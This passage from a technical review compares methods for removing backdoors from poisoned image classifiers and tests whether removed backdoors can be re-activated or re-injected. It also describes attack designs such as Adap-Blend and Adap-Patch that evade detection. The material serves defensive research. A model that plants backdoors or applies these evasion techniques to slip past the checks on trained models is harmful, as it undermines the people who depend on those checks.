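| SAU | plain | 37.2%, 0.3% | 38.4%, 1.8% | 36.7%, 0.2% |
| plain | SAU | 53.1%, 28.6% | 53.2%, 69.2% | 52.6%, 68.7% |
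| plain | plain | 46.7%, 2.5% | 46.4%, 38.0% | 46.7%, 13.7% |

The search for shared examples removes the backdoor, and the gentler penalty protects accuracy. Neither works well alone.

The penalty shrinks as soon as f moves away from the old wrong class, even if it moves to another wrong one. Wei and colleagues also report the share of triggered images that the purified model classifies correctly, which readers can use to check for this. On CIFAR-10, that share was 88.8% for BadNets, close to the clean accuracy of 89.3%. For SIG, the ASR was only 1.7%, but the model classified 58.0% of the triggered images correctly. It assigned about 40% to other wrong classes, so it would fail the stricter definition of removal.

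SAU worked against WaNet on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny ImageNet. Wei and colleagues point to the size of the trigger. They limited the change to any pixel value to 0.2, while WaNet's largest change averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10 and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet. The assumption behind the proof therefore did not hold on Tiny ImageNet. Trigger size can't be the whole explanation, because SAU removed BadNets on both benchmarks, even though BadNets' white square changes dark pixels by almost their full range. A smaller perturbation can evidently activate some backdoors without copying their triggers, as the patterns recovered by Neural Cleanse did.

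### Perturbing the network instead of the image

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, leave the images alone and perturb the neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs h by weights w, adds a constant b and applies a simple function σ. Their method, ANP, rescales both parts:

σ((1 + δ)·w·h + (1 + ξ)·b), with δ and ξ between −ε and ε

The inner step chooses δ and ξ for every neuron to maximize the loss on clean images. Under the same limit ε, backdoored models made more errors than a clean model and assigned most of the misclassified images to the target class, even though no image contained the trigger.

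Wu and Wang attribute this to neurons that respond to the trigger but are dormant on clean images. Suppose that for a clean image such a neuron has w·h = −1.0 and b = 0.8. The sum is −0.2, so the neuron does not fire if it outputs zero for negative sums. With ε = 0.4, the perturbation can change w·h to −0.6 and b to 1.12. The sum is then 0.52, and the neuron fires as if the trigger were present.

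The outer step gives each neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights, and chooses the masks to minimise

α·L(m·w, b) + (1 − α)·max L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b)

where L is the average loss on the clean images. The first term preserves ordinary accuracy, and the second favours masks that keep the model stable when its neurons are perturbed. The defender then switches off all neurons with a mask below 0.2 and leaves the other weights unchanged. For ResNet-18, this means learning 4,810 mask values instead of retraining 11 million weights, so a small clean set can be enough.

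ANP's results depend on the strength of its search, which varies with ε and the number of steps. Against the blended pattern with ε = 0.4, the ASR was 0.5% with one search step but 31.3% with ten. With ε = 0.1, it was 65.2% with one step and 0.9% with ten. A search that is too weak misses the backdoor neurons, while one that is too strong makes many harmless neurons look like backdoor neurons. Wu and Wang suggest choosing the settings on a model with a known backdoor, then using them on a model whose backdoor is unknown.

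*One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* (Chai and Chen, 2022) identified two other weaknesses. With only ten clean images, the perturbed neurons no longer pointed clearly to the target class. In a small network, pruning a neuron can also remove a whole channel of information that the network needs to classify clean images. Adversarial weight masking, the method the paper proposes, gives each weight its own mask. The masks can take intermediate values, so the method can weaken a connection without removing it.

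To find the harmful weights, it goes back to perturbing images. The inner step looks for one pattern Δ that raises the loss on all the clean images, with a limit τ on the sum of its absolute pixel changes. The outer step chooses the masks that minimise

α·L(x; m·θ) + β·L(x + Δ; m·θ) + γ·Σ|m|

The last term pushes the masks towards zero, so the method keeps a weight only if it helps with classification. The min-max problem is the same as I-BAU's, except that the outer step optimises the masks instead of the weights. The formula is the correct version to implement, because the published algorithm listing reverses the signs of both updates.

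Most of the gain seems to come from the finer masks. On a BadNets model with ten clean images, they raised ANP's accuracy from 53.3% to 73.3% and cut the ASR from 34.4% to 10.2%. Adding the search for Δ raised accuracy to 80.4% without lowering the ASR further.

### The original results

These are average results on CIFAR-10 from the papers that introduced the methods.

| Method | Clean images | Attacks | Clean accuracy, before and after | ASR, before and after |
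|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 5,000 | 7 | 85.1%, 83.3% | 99.6%, 10.5% |
| Progressive Backdoor Erasing | 2,500 | 5 | 94.6%, 93.8% | 99.5%, 1.0% |
| SAU | 2,500 | 5 of 7 | 90.6%, 90.1% | 98.2%, 3.0% |
| ANP | 500 | 6 | 94.0%, 92.5% | 97.6%, 1.2% |
| Adversarial weight masking | 10 | 5 | 88.2%, 75.1% | 99.5%, 9.8% |

The SAU row covers BadNets, the blended pattern, the input-dependent trigger, LF and SIG. The table can't be used to rank the methods, because the papers used different networks, attacks and amounts of clean data. The papers also seem to define the ASR differently. Zeng and colleagues, like Chai and Chen, treat an ASR of about 10% as the level of a clean model, which suggests that they include images that really belong to the target class when they calculate it. The other figures near 10% in the table may therefore mean that the backdoor was almost completely removed.

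I-BAU was faster than earlier methods, taking about 7 seconds on average to bring the ASR below 20%, compared with 385 seconds for Neural Cleanse. On a model with seven triggers for seven different classes, in which Neural Cleanse detected nothing, I-BAU reduced the average ASR from 98.4% to 13.0%, although accuracy fell from 86.0% to 77.4%. For CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues report I-BAU's results at the point where its accuracy matched that of the most effective competing defense, a stopping rule that a real defender could not apply.

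Later tests by other groups were less favourable to I-BAU. With 100 clean images and a TrojanNN watermark, Zeng and colleagues reported an ASR of 4.0% and an accuracy of 76.9%. Chai and Chen ran I-BAU with the same number of images on a similar small network and got an ASR of 30.3% and an accuracy of 81.0%. Their attack poisoned 5% of the data instead of 20%, and the higher accuracy suggests that they may also have stopped the unlearning earlier. On ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, I-BAU left the ASR at 97.8%.

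The gap is wider for ANP. Wu and Wang reduced the ASR of the blended pattern to 0.5% with 500 clean images, but when Wei and colleagues tested ANP with five times as many, the ASR was still 84.9%. Their tests used a slightly different network and the standard settings of BackdoorBench, a shared test suite. A method's own paper is therefore weak evidence of how the method will perform elsewhere, and the comparison Zhu and colleagues published in 2026 is a better guide.

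## Which backdoors survive removal, and what does removal cost?

Zhu and colleagues ran eight existing removal methods on the same backdoored ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10. They gave 2,500 clean images to each method that needs them. Five of the methods have come up already: Neural Cleanse, BTI-DBF, ANP, I-BAU and SAU. The other three, RNP, EP and CLP, switch off suspicious neurons, as ANP does. CLP looks for groups of neurons whose output can react unusually strongly to changes in their input, and needs no images to find them.

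The table shows the ASR that remained after each method, in per cent. The last column is clean accuracy, averaged over the eight attacks.

| Method | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Refool | Input-dependent | SSBA | SIG | Narcissus | Mean ASR | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 89.9 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.4 | 0.0 | 11.4 | 18.3 | 2.7 | 10.3 | 99.6 | 80.9 | 28.1 | 89.2 |
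| BTI-DBF | 1.6 | 5.6 | 8.9 | 20.6 | 3.8 | 9.5 | 83.3 | 1.4 | 16.8 | 85.1 |
| ANP | 0.2 | 4.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 12.0 | 97.5 | 15.3 | 85.8 |
| RNP | 0.7 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 71.9 | 99.5 | 23.3 | 86.6 |
| EP | 0.9 | 54.5 | 15.9 | 99.3 | 42.5 | 5.3 | 93.9 | 100.0 | 51.5 | 88.0 |
| CLP | 6.1 | 92.1 | 61.9 | 100.0 | 27.6 | 0.8 | 99.7 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 70.4 |
| I-BAU | 1.5 | 46.4 | 2.8 | 12.3 | 4.3 | 9.6 | 93.6 | 99.7 | 33.8 | 86.8 |
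| SAU | 2.4 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 6.8 | 12.1 | 35.2 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 83.8 |

The two clean-label attacks, SIG and Narcissus, account for much of the difference between the methods. Without them, I-BAU's mean ASR would be 12.8% instead of 33.8%, and Neural Cleanse's would be 7.3% instead of 28.1%. ANP and RNP would have the lowest means, 2.2% and 2.5%, ahead of SAU at 5.7%. I-BAU barely reduced the ASR of Narcissus, from 99.78% to 99.68%.

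SAU was the only one of the eight methods that cut the attack success rate (ASR) of both clean-label attacks by more than half. It also reduced accuracy by 6.1 points, or about 600 more mistakes on 10,000 clean test images, compared with 0.7 points for Neural Cleanse. But a larger loss of accuracy doesn't guarantee better removal. On the Refool model, CLP reduced accuracy to 24.3%, and the trigger still worked every time.

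Zhu and colleagues were comparing these methods with one of their own, BI-BAU, so they had little incentive to get the best results from the others. They report an ASR of 35.2% for SIG after SAU, compared with 1.7% in SAU's original paper. But they report a better result for ANP against the blended pattern, 4.3%, than the 84.9% Wei and colleagues found with the same number of clean images.

The paper's text and tables also disagree in places. Zhu and colleagues write that BTI-DBF fails against Narcissus with an ASR of 80.88%, but their table lists that figure for Neural Cleanse and 1.44% for BTI-DBF. BTI-DBF's average is correct only with 1.44%. For the blended pattern, BTI-DBF has an ASR of 5.6% in this comparison and 82.6% in a second one on the same benchmark and type of network. Its accuracy also differs (83.6% and 88.9%), so these are probably separate runs, the first of which lost more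 accuracy but weakened the backdoor more. Zhu and colleagues also describe I-BAU as poor against most attacks, although it reduced the ASR to below 13% for five of the eight.

### Orthogonality and linearity

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied 14 attacks and 12 defences in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* and found that existing defences often fail on certain attacks. They looked for the reason in two properties of the attacks, orthogonality and linearity. Both are based on viewing a backdoored network as having learned two tasks, classifying clean images and responding to the trigger.

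The backdoor task and the clean task are orthogonal when the gradients of their losses with respect to the weights are at right angles. Each gradient gives the direction in which changing the weights affects that task's loss fastest, so when the tasks are orthogonal, a small step that undoes the backdoor hardly affects the clean task.

Suppose a network has only two weights, and learning the clean task moved them in the direction c = (1, 0). If planting the backdoor then moved them by b = (0, 1), the defender can subtract b without moving the weights along c. If planting the backdoor instead moved them by b = (0.8, 0.6), the angle between b and c is 37 degrees, and subtracting b moves the weights back by 0.8 along c, the direction the clean task needs.

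A cautious defender could refuse any movement along c and subtract only (0, 0.6). That leaves a shift of (0.8, 0), and its component along b is

0.8·0.8 + 0·0.6 = 0.64

So 64% of the backdoor's original shift remains. The defender has to either accept some damage to the clean task or leave part of the backdoor in place. In a real network the gradients change during training, so two fixed arrows are only a rough picture.

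Linearity concerns how the network carries out the backdoor. According to the summary of the earlier work in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), a network that has almost perfectly learned its backdoor carries it out by an affine map. Such a map multiplies its input by fixed weights and adds constants, like the linear classifiers used earlier to calculate boundary distances.

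An invented example shows why a linear response to the trigger could help a defender. Suppose the full trigger raises the target class's score by 5. If the response is linear, a fifth of the trigger raises the score by 1, and a gradient-based search gets useful information from its first step. But the response might instead be max(0, 50a − 45), where a is the trigger's strength, from 0 to 1. The full trigger still adds 5, but the score doesn't change until a exceeds 0.9. On a clean image the gradient in the trigger's direction is zero, so it doesn't help the search find the trigger.

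Zhang and colleagues scored all 14 attacks on both properties, using CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18. Zhu and colleagues describe Refool, SIG and Narcissus as attacks with low orthogonality. This makes sense for Narcissus, because its trigger is a pattern that pushes images towards the inside of the target class. A network that responds to the pattern probably relies on some of the features it uses to recognise real members of the class.

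But low orthogonality explains only some of the results in the table. ANP, SAU and RNP all reduced Refool's ASR below 5%. The blended pattern, which is not listed as a low-orthogonality attack, survived I-BAU, EP and CLP.

Zhu and colleagues also tested an idealised removal, in which the defender fine-tunes the model on real triggered images and a few clean ones. This reduced the ASR to 0.0% for SIG, 0.5% for Narcissus and 2.6% for Refool. Accuracy fell by 2.9, 4.9 and 0.3 points, respectively, compared with 2.0 to 4.9 points for the other backdoors in the same experiment. So when the defender had the trigger, suppressing the entangled backdoors did not clearly reduce accuracy more than suppressing the others. A larger reduction would be expected if overlap between the two tasks were the main obstacle. For SIG and Narcissus, the harder problem may be finding perturbations that act like the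 trigger.

### Attacks that hide among clean images

Many defences rely on latent separability: in the network's features, triggered images form a cluster apart from the clean images of the target class. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, confirmed this for a diverse set of existing attacks, then designed attacks that avoid it. Adap-Blend uses a blended pattern and Adap-Patch uses patches. Both change the usual recipe for poisoning in two ways:

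- The attacker adds the trigger to some training images but leaves their correct labels in place. The trigger then no longer guarantees the target label, so the network cannot rely on it alone and has to take the rest of the image into account.
- The attacker poisons the training data with weakened triggers and uses the full-strength trigger only at test time. The poisoned images look more like clean ones during training, while the stronger trigger keeps the attack effective later.

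The first change is the same countermeasure that could shorten the boundary distances on which Burn depends. It also makes the backdoor less reliable. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the ASR before removal was 84.9% for Adap-Blend and 88.0% for Adap-Patch, compared with over 99% for the eight attacks in the table above. These are the figures after removal:

| Method | Adap-Blend: accuracy | Adap-Blend: ASR | Adap-Patch: accuracy | Adap-Patch: ASR |
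|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 84.9% | 90.7% | 88.0% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.5% | 30.4% | 87.8% | 16.8% |
| ANP | 87.3% | 17.3% | 83.3% | 32.9% |
| RNP | 77.4% | 12.3% | 75.4% | 73.5% |
| SAU | 84.1% | 5.5% | 85.4% | 31.9% |

None of the four methods brought the success rates of both attacks below 30%. RNP reduced accuracy by more than 13 points on each attack and still left most of the Adap-Patch backdoor intact. Zhu and colleagues don't report results for Neural Cleanse or I-BAU on these attacks, so it is unknown whether either would have done better.

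### Which clean images the defender has, and how many

In these tests, the defender's clean images come from the original training set. This favours the defender, because someone who downloads a model usually has to collect similar images from elsewhere. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, February 2025) found that how well removal works can vary substantially with the source and distribution of the clean data.

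The number of clean images also matters. In a Cambridge master's thesis, *Evaluating Backdoor Unlearning*, Aramandla (2024) tested several methods on CIFAR-10 with 100 to 3,000 clean images. The table shows accuracy and ASR for a pattern blended into 10% of the training images at 20% opacity. Before removal, accuracy was 91.5% and ASR was almost 100%. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean images, then trains the original to match the copy's internal activation patterns.

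| Method | 100 images | 500 images | 3,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean images | 90.4%, 100.0% | 89.3%, 95.6% | 85.2%, 10.0% |
| NAD | 62.3%, 9.9% | 79.3%, 3.5% | 86.4%, 2.5% |
| ANP | 86.2%, 0.8% | 86.5%, 0.8% | 91.4%, 0.2% |
| I-BAU | 91.3%, 100.0% | 91.0%, 100.0% | 86.0%, 45.0% |

Extra images mainly improved NAD's accuracy on clean images. Even with only 100 images, NAD suppressed the backdoor, but the resulting model misclassified more than a third of clean images. ANP needed very few images to handle this attack.

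ANP was much less reliable when the attacker had poisoned less of the data. When 10% of the training images carried a faint patch, ANP reduced the ASR to between 3% and 7%, depending on the number of clean images. When only 1% carried the patch, the ASR stayed between 34% and 98%. Fine-tuning showed the opposite pattern for the blended trigger, removing it more easily at 1% than at 10%. A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate therefore can't use such results to choose a method.

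### Sensitivity to tuning

I-BAU was the least stable method in the thesis. The defender has to choose settings such as the number of steps in I-BAU's search for a perturbation and the share of each batch to perturb. Unsuitable settings can make the updates grow so large that the model becomes useless. Aramandla calls this a gradient explosion and records it as 0% accuracy and 100% ASR.

The thesis contains 40 results for I-BAU, covering four attacks, two poisoning rates and five sizes of clean set. Counted by outcome, they look like this:

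| Outcome | Number of results |
|---|---|
| Gradient explosion | 12 |
| Accuracy below 30%, with a low ASR | 2 |
| Usable model, but an ASR of 45% or more | 17 |
| Usable model and an ASR below 10% | 9 |

Aramandla adjusted the settings in a few experiments but mostly recorded the explosions without further tuning, because the aim was to see how the methods behave rather than to get the best result from each. The count therefore indicates the risk of using I-BAU with little tuning rather than its best possible performance.

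The type of attack seems to matter at least as much as the settings. Eight of the nine successes were against the patch. Against the two blended patterns, I-BAU never reduced the ASR below 45%, which is close to the 46.4% that Zhu and colleagues found for their blended pattern. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) tested I-BAU against BadNets, WaNet and the input-dependent trigger on three benchmarks. They reduced the ASR to 10% or less in 24 of 27 attempts, and Zhu and colleagues also had good results against these three attacks.

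Song and colleagues saved the model after different numbers of unlearning rounds, discarded the versions with an ASR above 10%, and kept the most accurate of the rest. Measuring the ASR requires knowing the trigger, which a real defender would not know. Aramandla's fine-tuning also relies on this knowledge, because it stops early once the ASR is low enough.

### What average accuracy hides

Song and colleagues wanted to know what removal does to performance that the model had before. They compared the accuracy of every class before and after removal. For class c, let R_c be the change in its accuracy and w_c its share of the test images. The change in overall accuracy is then

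Δ = Σ_c w_c·R_c

One class out of 100 barely affects this sum, however much accuracy it loses, and gains in other classes can cancel a loss completely.

An invented test set of 1,000 images, with 100 in each of ten classes, shows both the problem and a limit of measuring by class. Suppose a backdoored model classifies 900 of them correctly, and removal changes its answers in only three classes:

| Class | Correct before | Newly wrong | Newly correct | Correct after |
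|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 90 | 22 | 2 | 70 |
| Cats | 70 | 3 | 23 | 90 |
| Ships | 95 | 4 | 4 | 95 |
| Other seven classes | 645 | 0 | 0 | 645 |
| Total | 900 | 29 | 29 | 900 |

Accuracy is 90% before and after removal, but the model now misclassifies 29 images that it used to get right. Comparing accuracy by class reveals the 20-point loss for birds but shows no loss for ships, even though four ships that the model used to recognise are now misclassified. Only an image-by-image comparison would find all 29, and Song and colleagues did not do one.

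They applied six methods to ResNet-type classifiers, repeating each removal up to three times with a different 5% of the training data as clean images. One of the six, D3, fine-tunes the model while pushing its weights away from their backdoored starting point. These are some of the results, all for models that passed the 10% limit on the ASR:

| Benchmark | Attack | Method | Change in average accuracy (points) | Loss in the worst class (points) |
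|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Input-dependent | ANP | +0.1 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | Fine-tuning | −0.6 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | ANP | −1.9 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | I-BAU | −4.6 | 29.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Input-dependent | D3 | +0.7 | 25.0 |
| GTSRB | Input-dependent | I-BAU | +0.7 | 25.2 |

In the last row, which covers German traffic signs, removal fully succeeded by the usual measures, with an ASR of 0.85% and slightly higher accuracy than before. For one kind of sign, however, the model misclassified about a quarter of the images it had classified correctly before removal.

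Some of these losses are probably due to chance, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class and the worst of 100 classes will lose several points after almost any retraining. The 13.7-point loss from plain fine-tuning roughly indicates how large this effect can be. The losses for ANP, I-BAU and D3 are about two to four times as large, and D3's worst class lost 24 to 26 points in all three repetitions, so chance is unlikely to explain them fully.

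To measure how far the damage spreads beyond the worst class, Song and colleagues also averaged the losses over the worst-affected fifth of the classes. For BadNets on CIFAR-100, the average loss was 12.4 points for ANP and 17.3 for I-BAU. ANP did the most damage to a single class, while I-BAU harmed many classes moderately.

For ANP, that single class was the attacker's target in all three repetitions. Measuring the target class separately, as Yu does, would reveal this failure. But in 36 of the 48 combinations of benchmark, attack and method, the target was never the worst-affected class. With WaNet on GTSRB, the target class lost nothing under any of the methods, while other classes lost up to 16.4 points.

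Different methods also tended to harm different classes. For each method, Song and colleagues listed the fifth of the classes it harmed most. They then compared the lists in pairs, dividing the number of classes on both lists by the number on at least one. The median was 0.22, which means two lists of 20 classes would share about seven. So a defender can't list the vulnerable classes in advance and has to check every class after each removal. This requires enough labelled images of each class, which a small clean set may not provide. With 2,500 images spread over CIFAR-100, there are only about 25 per class, and the defender has already used them for the unlearning.

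### What the usual evaluations leave out

Most papers on removal report the attack success rate (ASR) and average clean accuracy. BackdoorBench, the shared test suite, also measures how many triggered images the purified model classifies correctly, and combines changes in performance into a single score. Neither of these additional measures shows how the drop in clean accuracy is distributed across classes.

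Even the standard figures are hard to compare between papers. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad and colleagues, November 2025) reviews how researchers evaluate backdoor defences. According to Song and colleagues' summary, it found substantial differences in experimental protocols, measures, settings, and assumptions about the attacker and defender. These differences could help explain why ANP's results for the blended pattern vary so much between papers.

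## Can a removed backdoor be brought back, and why?

Researchers test whether a purified model retains traces of a backdoor by planting one, removing it with a published method, confirming that the ASR is low, and then measuring how far a limited effort raises the ASR again. The tester acts as the original attacker, so they know the trigger and the target class.

To test whether a removed backdoor can be brought back, some researchers search for a slightly altered trigger that works on the unchanged purified model. Others train the model further on data that include a few new poisoned examples. A high attack success rate (ASR) in either test doesn't prove that the old backdoor survived, because the altered trigger may be an ordinary adversarial example, and the new poisoned examples may have taught the model the backdoor again, which is called re-injection. Re-activation instead uses what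 remains of the old backdoor after removal.

Researchers can separate these possibilities by running the same test on a clean model. If the test raises a purified model's ASR to 90% and a clean model's to 85%, the purified model is only slightly worse than one that never had a backdoor. If the clean model's ASR stays at 5%, removal probably left much of the backdoor in place.

### Retraining on a few poisoned examples

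Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) introduced the retuning test for purified models in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They briefly trained each CIFAR-10 model on 1,000 images, at most ten of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. The number had to be this small for the comparison with a clean model to work. They used fewer than ten for the BadNets attack because they found that ten would significantly raise a clean model's ASR.

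They also tested a model after "exact purification", which fine-tunes the backdoored model on correctly labelled images containing the real trigger, as the idealised removal in the previous section does. The result shows what thorough removal might achieve.

The removal method FT-SAM fine-tunes on clean images and searches for weights at which small changes don't raise the loss. Another method, FST, resets the network's last layer and fine-tunes it so that its features shift away from the old ones. The table shows the ASR before and after retuning for ResNet-18 models with 5% of the training data poisoned. LC is a clean-label attack.

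| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.6%, 0.2% | 0.9%, 8.1% | 0.6%, 1.3% | 0.8%, 1.3% |
| Exact purification | 0.9%, 1.1% | 3.4%, 4.9% | 0.5%, 2.5% | 0.5%, 0.4% |
| ANP | 4.2%, 100% | 0.3%, 54.9% | 0.4%, 82.7% | 0.9%, 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 1.6%, 100% | 5.8%, 100% | 1.6%, 94.0% | 2.5%, 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 2.1%, 100% | 2.0%, 78.9% | 4.8%, 72.2% | 3.1%, 97.9% |
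| FST | 0.8%, 100% | 0.8%, 99.9% | 0.6%, 85.5% | 0.4%, 90.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.1%, 100% | 0.0%, 99.8% | 2.5%, 68.6% | 2.6%, 100% |

After retuning, models purified with the five practical methods had average attack success rates (ASRs) between 84% and 98%, compared with 2.7% for the clean model and 2.2% after exact purification. The blended pattern is the most striking case, because the retuning set contained only one poisoned image. That image completely restored the backdoor in the I-BAU model but raised the clean model's ASR to only 8.1%, a difference that re-injection alone can't explain.

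Retuning did not always bring the backdoor back. On ResNet-50, a larger network, it raised the ASR of I-BAU models to only 17.9% for BadNets and 23.7% for LC. When the original attack had poisoned 1% of the data, the ASR of ANP's model for the blended pattern stayed at 0.8%, below the clean model's 2.8%. The backdoor returned strongly in most of the other combinations, including on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

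### What the controls rule out

Starting from backdoored weights isn't enough on its own to make a purified model relapse easily. Exact purification starts from the same weights as the other purification methods, but the resulting model resists retuning about as well as a clean model. Comparing purified models only with a clean model couldn't establish this, because the clean model never had a backdoor.

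Some removal methods may make a model quicker to learn backdoors in general. Retuning a purified model on an unrelated trigger would test this. If the model relearned the old trigger much faster than it learned the new one, it must have kept something specific to the old one. Min and colleagues do not report such a test.

A low ASR after retuning can also mislead, because a badly damaged model may be unable to learn anything quickly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found this problem in research on making language models forget hazardous knowledge. Some of the models it tested regained little of that knowledge under further training only because their general behaviour had already collapsed. Every reinstatement result therefore has to be reported with the model's clean accuracy.

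Comparing an unlearned model with a model that never learned the removed material can also give different results on different datasets. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators that had unlearned a class with a generator retrained without that class. After the same further training, the unlearned generators produced fewer images of the forgotten class than the retrained one on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but they all produced more on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces.

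### Changing the trigger instead of the model

An attacker usually can't retrain a model that someone else has deployed, but can change its inputs. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024; not the Zhu of the 2026 comparison) looked for a single small perturbation that makes the old trigger work again on many images. It could change each pixel by at most 5% of its range.

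The table shows results for six removal methods on CIFAR-10, averaged over seven attacks. The first re-activation column is for a tester who has the model's weights, and the second is for one who can only submit images and see the scores.

| Removal method | ASR after removal | Re-activation with weights | Re-activation with queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
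| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |

On average, the search raised the ASR by 77 percentage points with the weights and 43 points with queries. These rises look like strong evidence that the backdoors survived, until one compares them with the results for clean models:

| Network and benchmark | With weights: clean, purified | With queries: clean, purified |
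|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0%, 93.9% | 57.0%, 59.9% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8%, 71.0% | 14.0%, 40.8% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.3%, 67.1% | 50.9%, 61.8% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8%, 85.2% | 43.6%, 51.0% |

In the first row, which covers the same experiments as the table above, most of the apparent re-activation would have happened without any backdoor. The average for purified models also includes four cases in which Neural Cleanse failed to remove the backdoor, so the ASR stayed between 97% and 100%. Without those four, the average with queries drops from 59.9% to 56.4%, slightly below the clean model's 57.0%. The average with the weights is still 93.3%, about eight points above the clean model's.

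The evidence from Tiny ImageNet is much better. Purified models are 31 points above clean ones when the tester has the weights and 27 points above when the tester can only query the model. Zhu, Liang and Wu conclude that purified models are significantly more vulnerable than clean ones. Their data support this overall, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the benchmark, and the rise in ASR alone greatly overstates it.

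They also tested whether an attacker could prepare the perturbation without access to the purified model, by applying other removal methods to copies of the backdoored one. Average success rates ranged from 70% to 99.5%. However, all seven figures for FT-SAM in these results are identical to those for I-BAU in the test where the attacker had the purified model's weights, so at least one of the two columns is probably a copying error.

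A defender can disrupt the search with queries by adding random noise to each input, but the model's accuracy falls quickly as the noise grows. Noise of up to 1% of the pixel range left an FST model with an accuracy of 91.6% and an ASR of 82.2%. Noise of up to 5% reduced accuracy to 67.2% and ASR to 58.2%.

### The query-based test

Min and colleagues also tried to re-activate backdoors by changing the input instead of the purified model's weights. They retuned a copy of the model, then trained a small network to perturb triggered images so that the purified model would respond to them as the retuned copy responds to the unperturbed ones. These perturbations raised the ASR by an average of 66 points across five removal methods on CIFAR-10. The purified model seldom assigned clean images with such perturbations to the target class.

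Attack success on clean models is lower than in the other re-activation study, partly by design. In a first version, the perturbations fooled clean models too, so Min and colleagues trained the small network to avoid fooling an exactly purified model, which stood in for a clean one. They interpret the low success on actual clean models as a sign that the perturbations depend on the leftover backdoor and are not ordinary adversarial examples. The result does show that some perturbations work on purified models but not on clean ones. However, it is little help in judging how much easier purified models are to fool, because the search rejected perturbations that would have fooled both.

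The "query-based" test is also harder to carry out than its name suggests, because preparing the perturbations involves retuning a copy of the purified model, which requires its weights. An attacker who doesn't know which removal method the defender used would have to use perturbations prepared for a different one, and these had an average ASR of 32.1%.

### Comparing activations inside the network

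Zhu, Liang and Wu also looked for the backdoor inside the network. Their Backdoor Existence Coefficient compares how the backdoored, purified and clean models respond to the same triggered images:

1. In each layer of the backdoored model, find the neurons that respond most to the trigger, using the trigger-activated change that Iwahana and colleagues later tried to reconstruct.
2. Record the activations of the corresponding neurons in all three models.
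3. Calculate how similar the purified model's activations are to the backdoored model's, and do the same for the clean model. The measure, centred kernel alignment, is close to 1 if images that look alike to one network also look alike to the other.
4. Rescale the result so that the clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1, and average it over the layers.

If P_l is the similarity between the purified and backdoored models in layer l, and C_l the similarity between the clean and backdoored ones, the coefficient for N layers is

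ρ = (1/N) · Σ_l (P_l − C_l) / (1 − C_l)

For a layer with C = 0.4 and P = 0.9, the term is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, so the purified model's activations are much closer to the backdoored model's than to a clean model's. Zhu, Liang and Wu found high coefficients in many models with an ASR near zero. For most attacks, backdoors were also easier to re-activate after removal by methods with higher coefficients, although each correlation is based on at most six removal methods.

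A high coefficient shows that activations have survived, but the network may no longer use them. FST scored notably high, and Zhu, Liang and Wu attribute this to the way it resets layers. Resetting the last layer can stop a signal from affecting the output even though earlier layers still produce it. Further training could reconnect the signal, but the coefficient doesn't measure how easily that happens.

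The coefficient may also be higher because a purified model is a lightly altered copy of the backdoored one, so most of its neurons will behave similarly whether or not they carry the backdoor. In a separately trained clean model, neurons in the same positions may do quite different things. Comparing the coefficient with that of an exactly purified model would help to separate a leftover backdoor from this inherited similarity.

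Low values are hard to interpret too. Zhu, Liang and Wu give the range as 0 to 1, but the coefficient becomes negative if the purified model is less similar to the backdoored model than the clean model is. With C = 0.9 and P = 0.8, for example, the term is −1. In their 2026 study, Zhu and colleagues therefore used a function to map the coefficient to a value between 0 and 1, and treated lower values as better. But this function maps 0 to 0.5, so a purified model that matches the clean one should score 0.5, and a much lower score means that it is less similar to the backdoored model than the clean model is.

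Their results also show how poorly the coefficient can predict reinstatement. For WaNet, the coefficient was 0.1765 for SAU and 0.1764 for their own method, BI-BAU, but after retuning, the ASR was 96.1% for SAU and 12.8% for BI-BAU. The two methods also had similar coefficients but very different retuning results for BadNets and the blended pattern. The coefficient can support other evidence of a leftover backdoor, but a low value doesn't show that a model is safe from retuning. A real defender also can't calculate it, because it requires triggered images and a clean reference model.

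### The path back to the backdoored model

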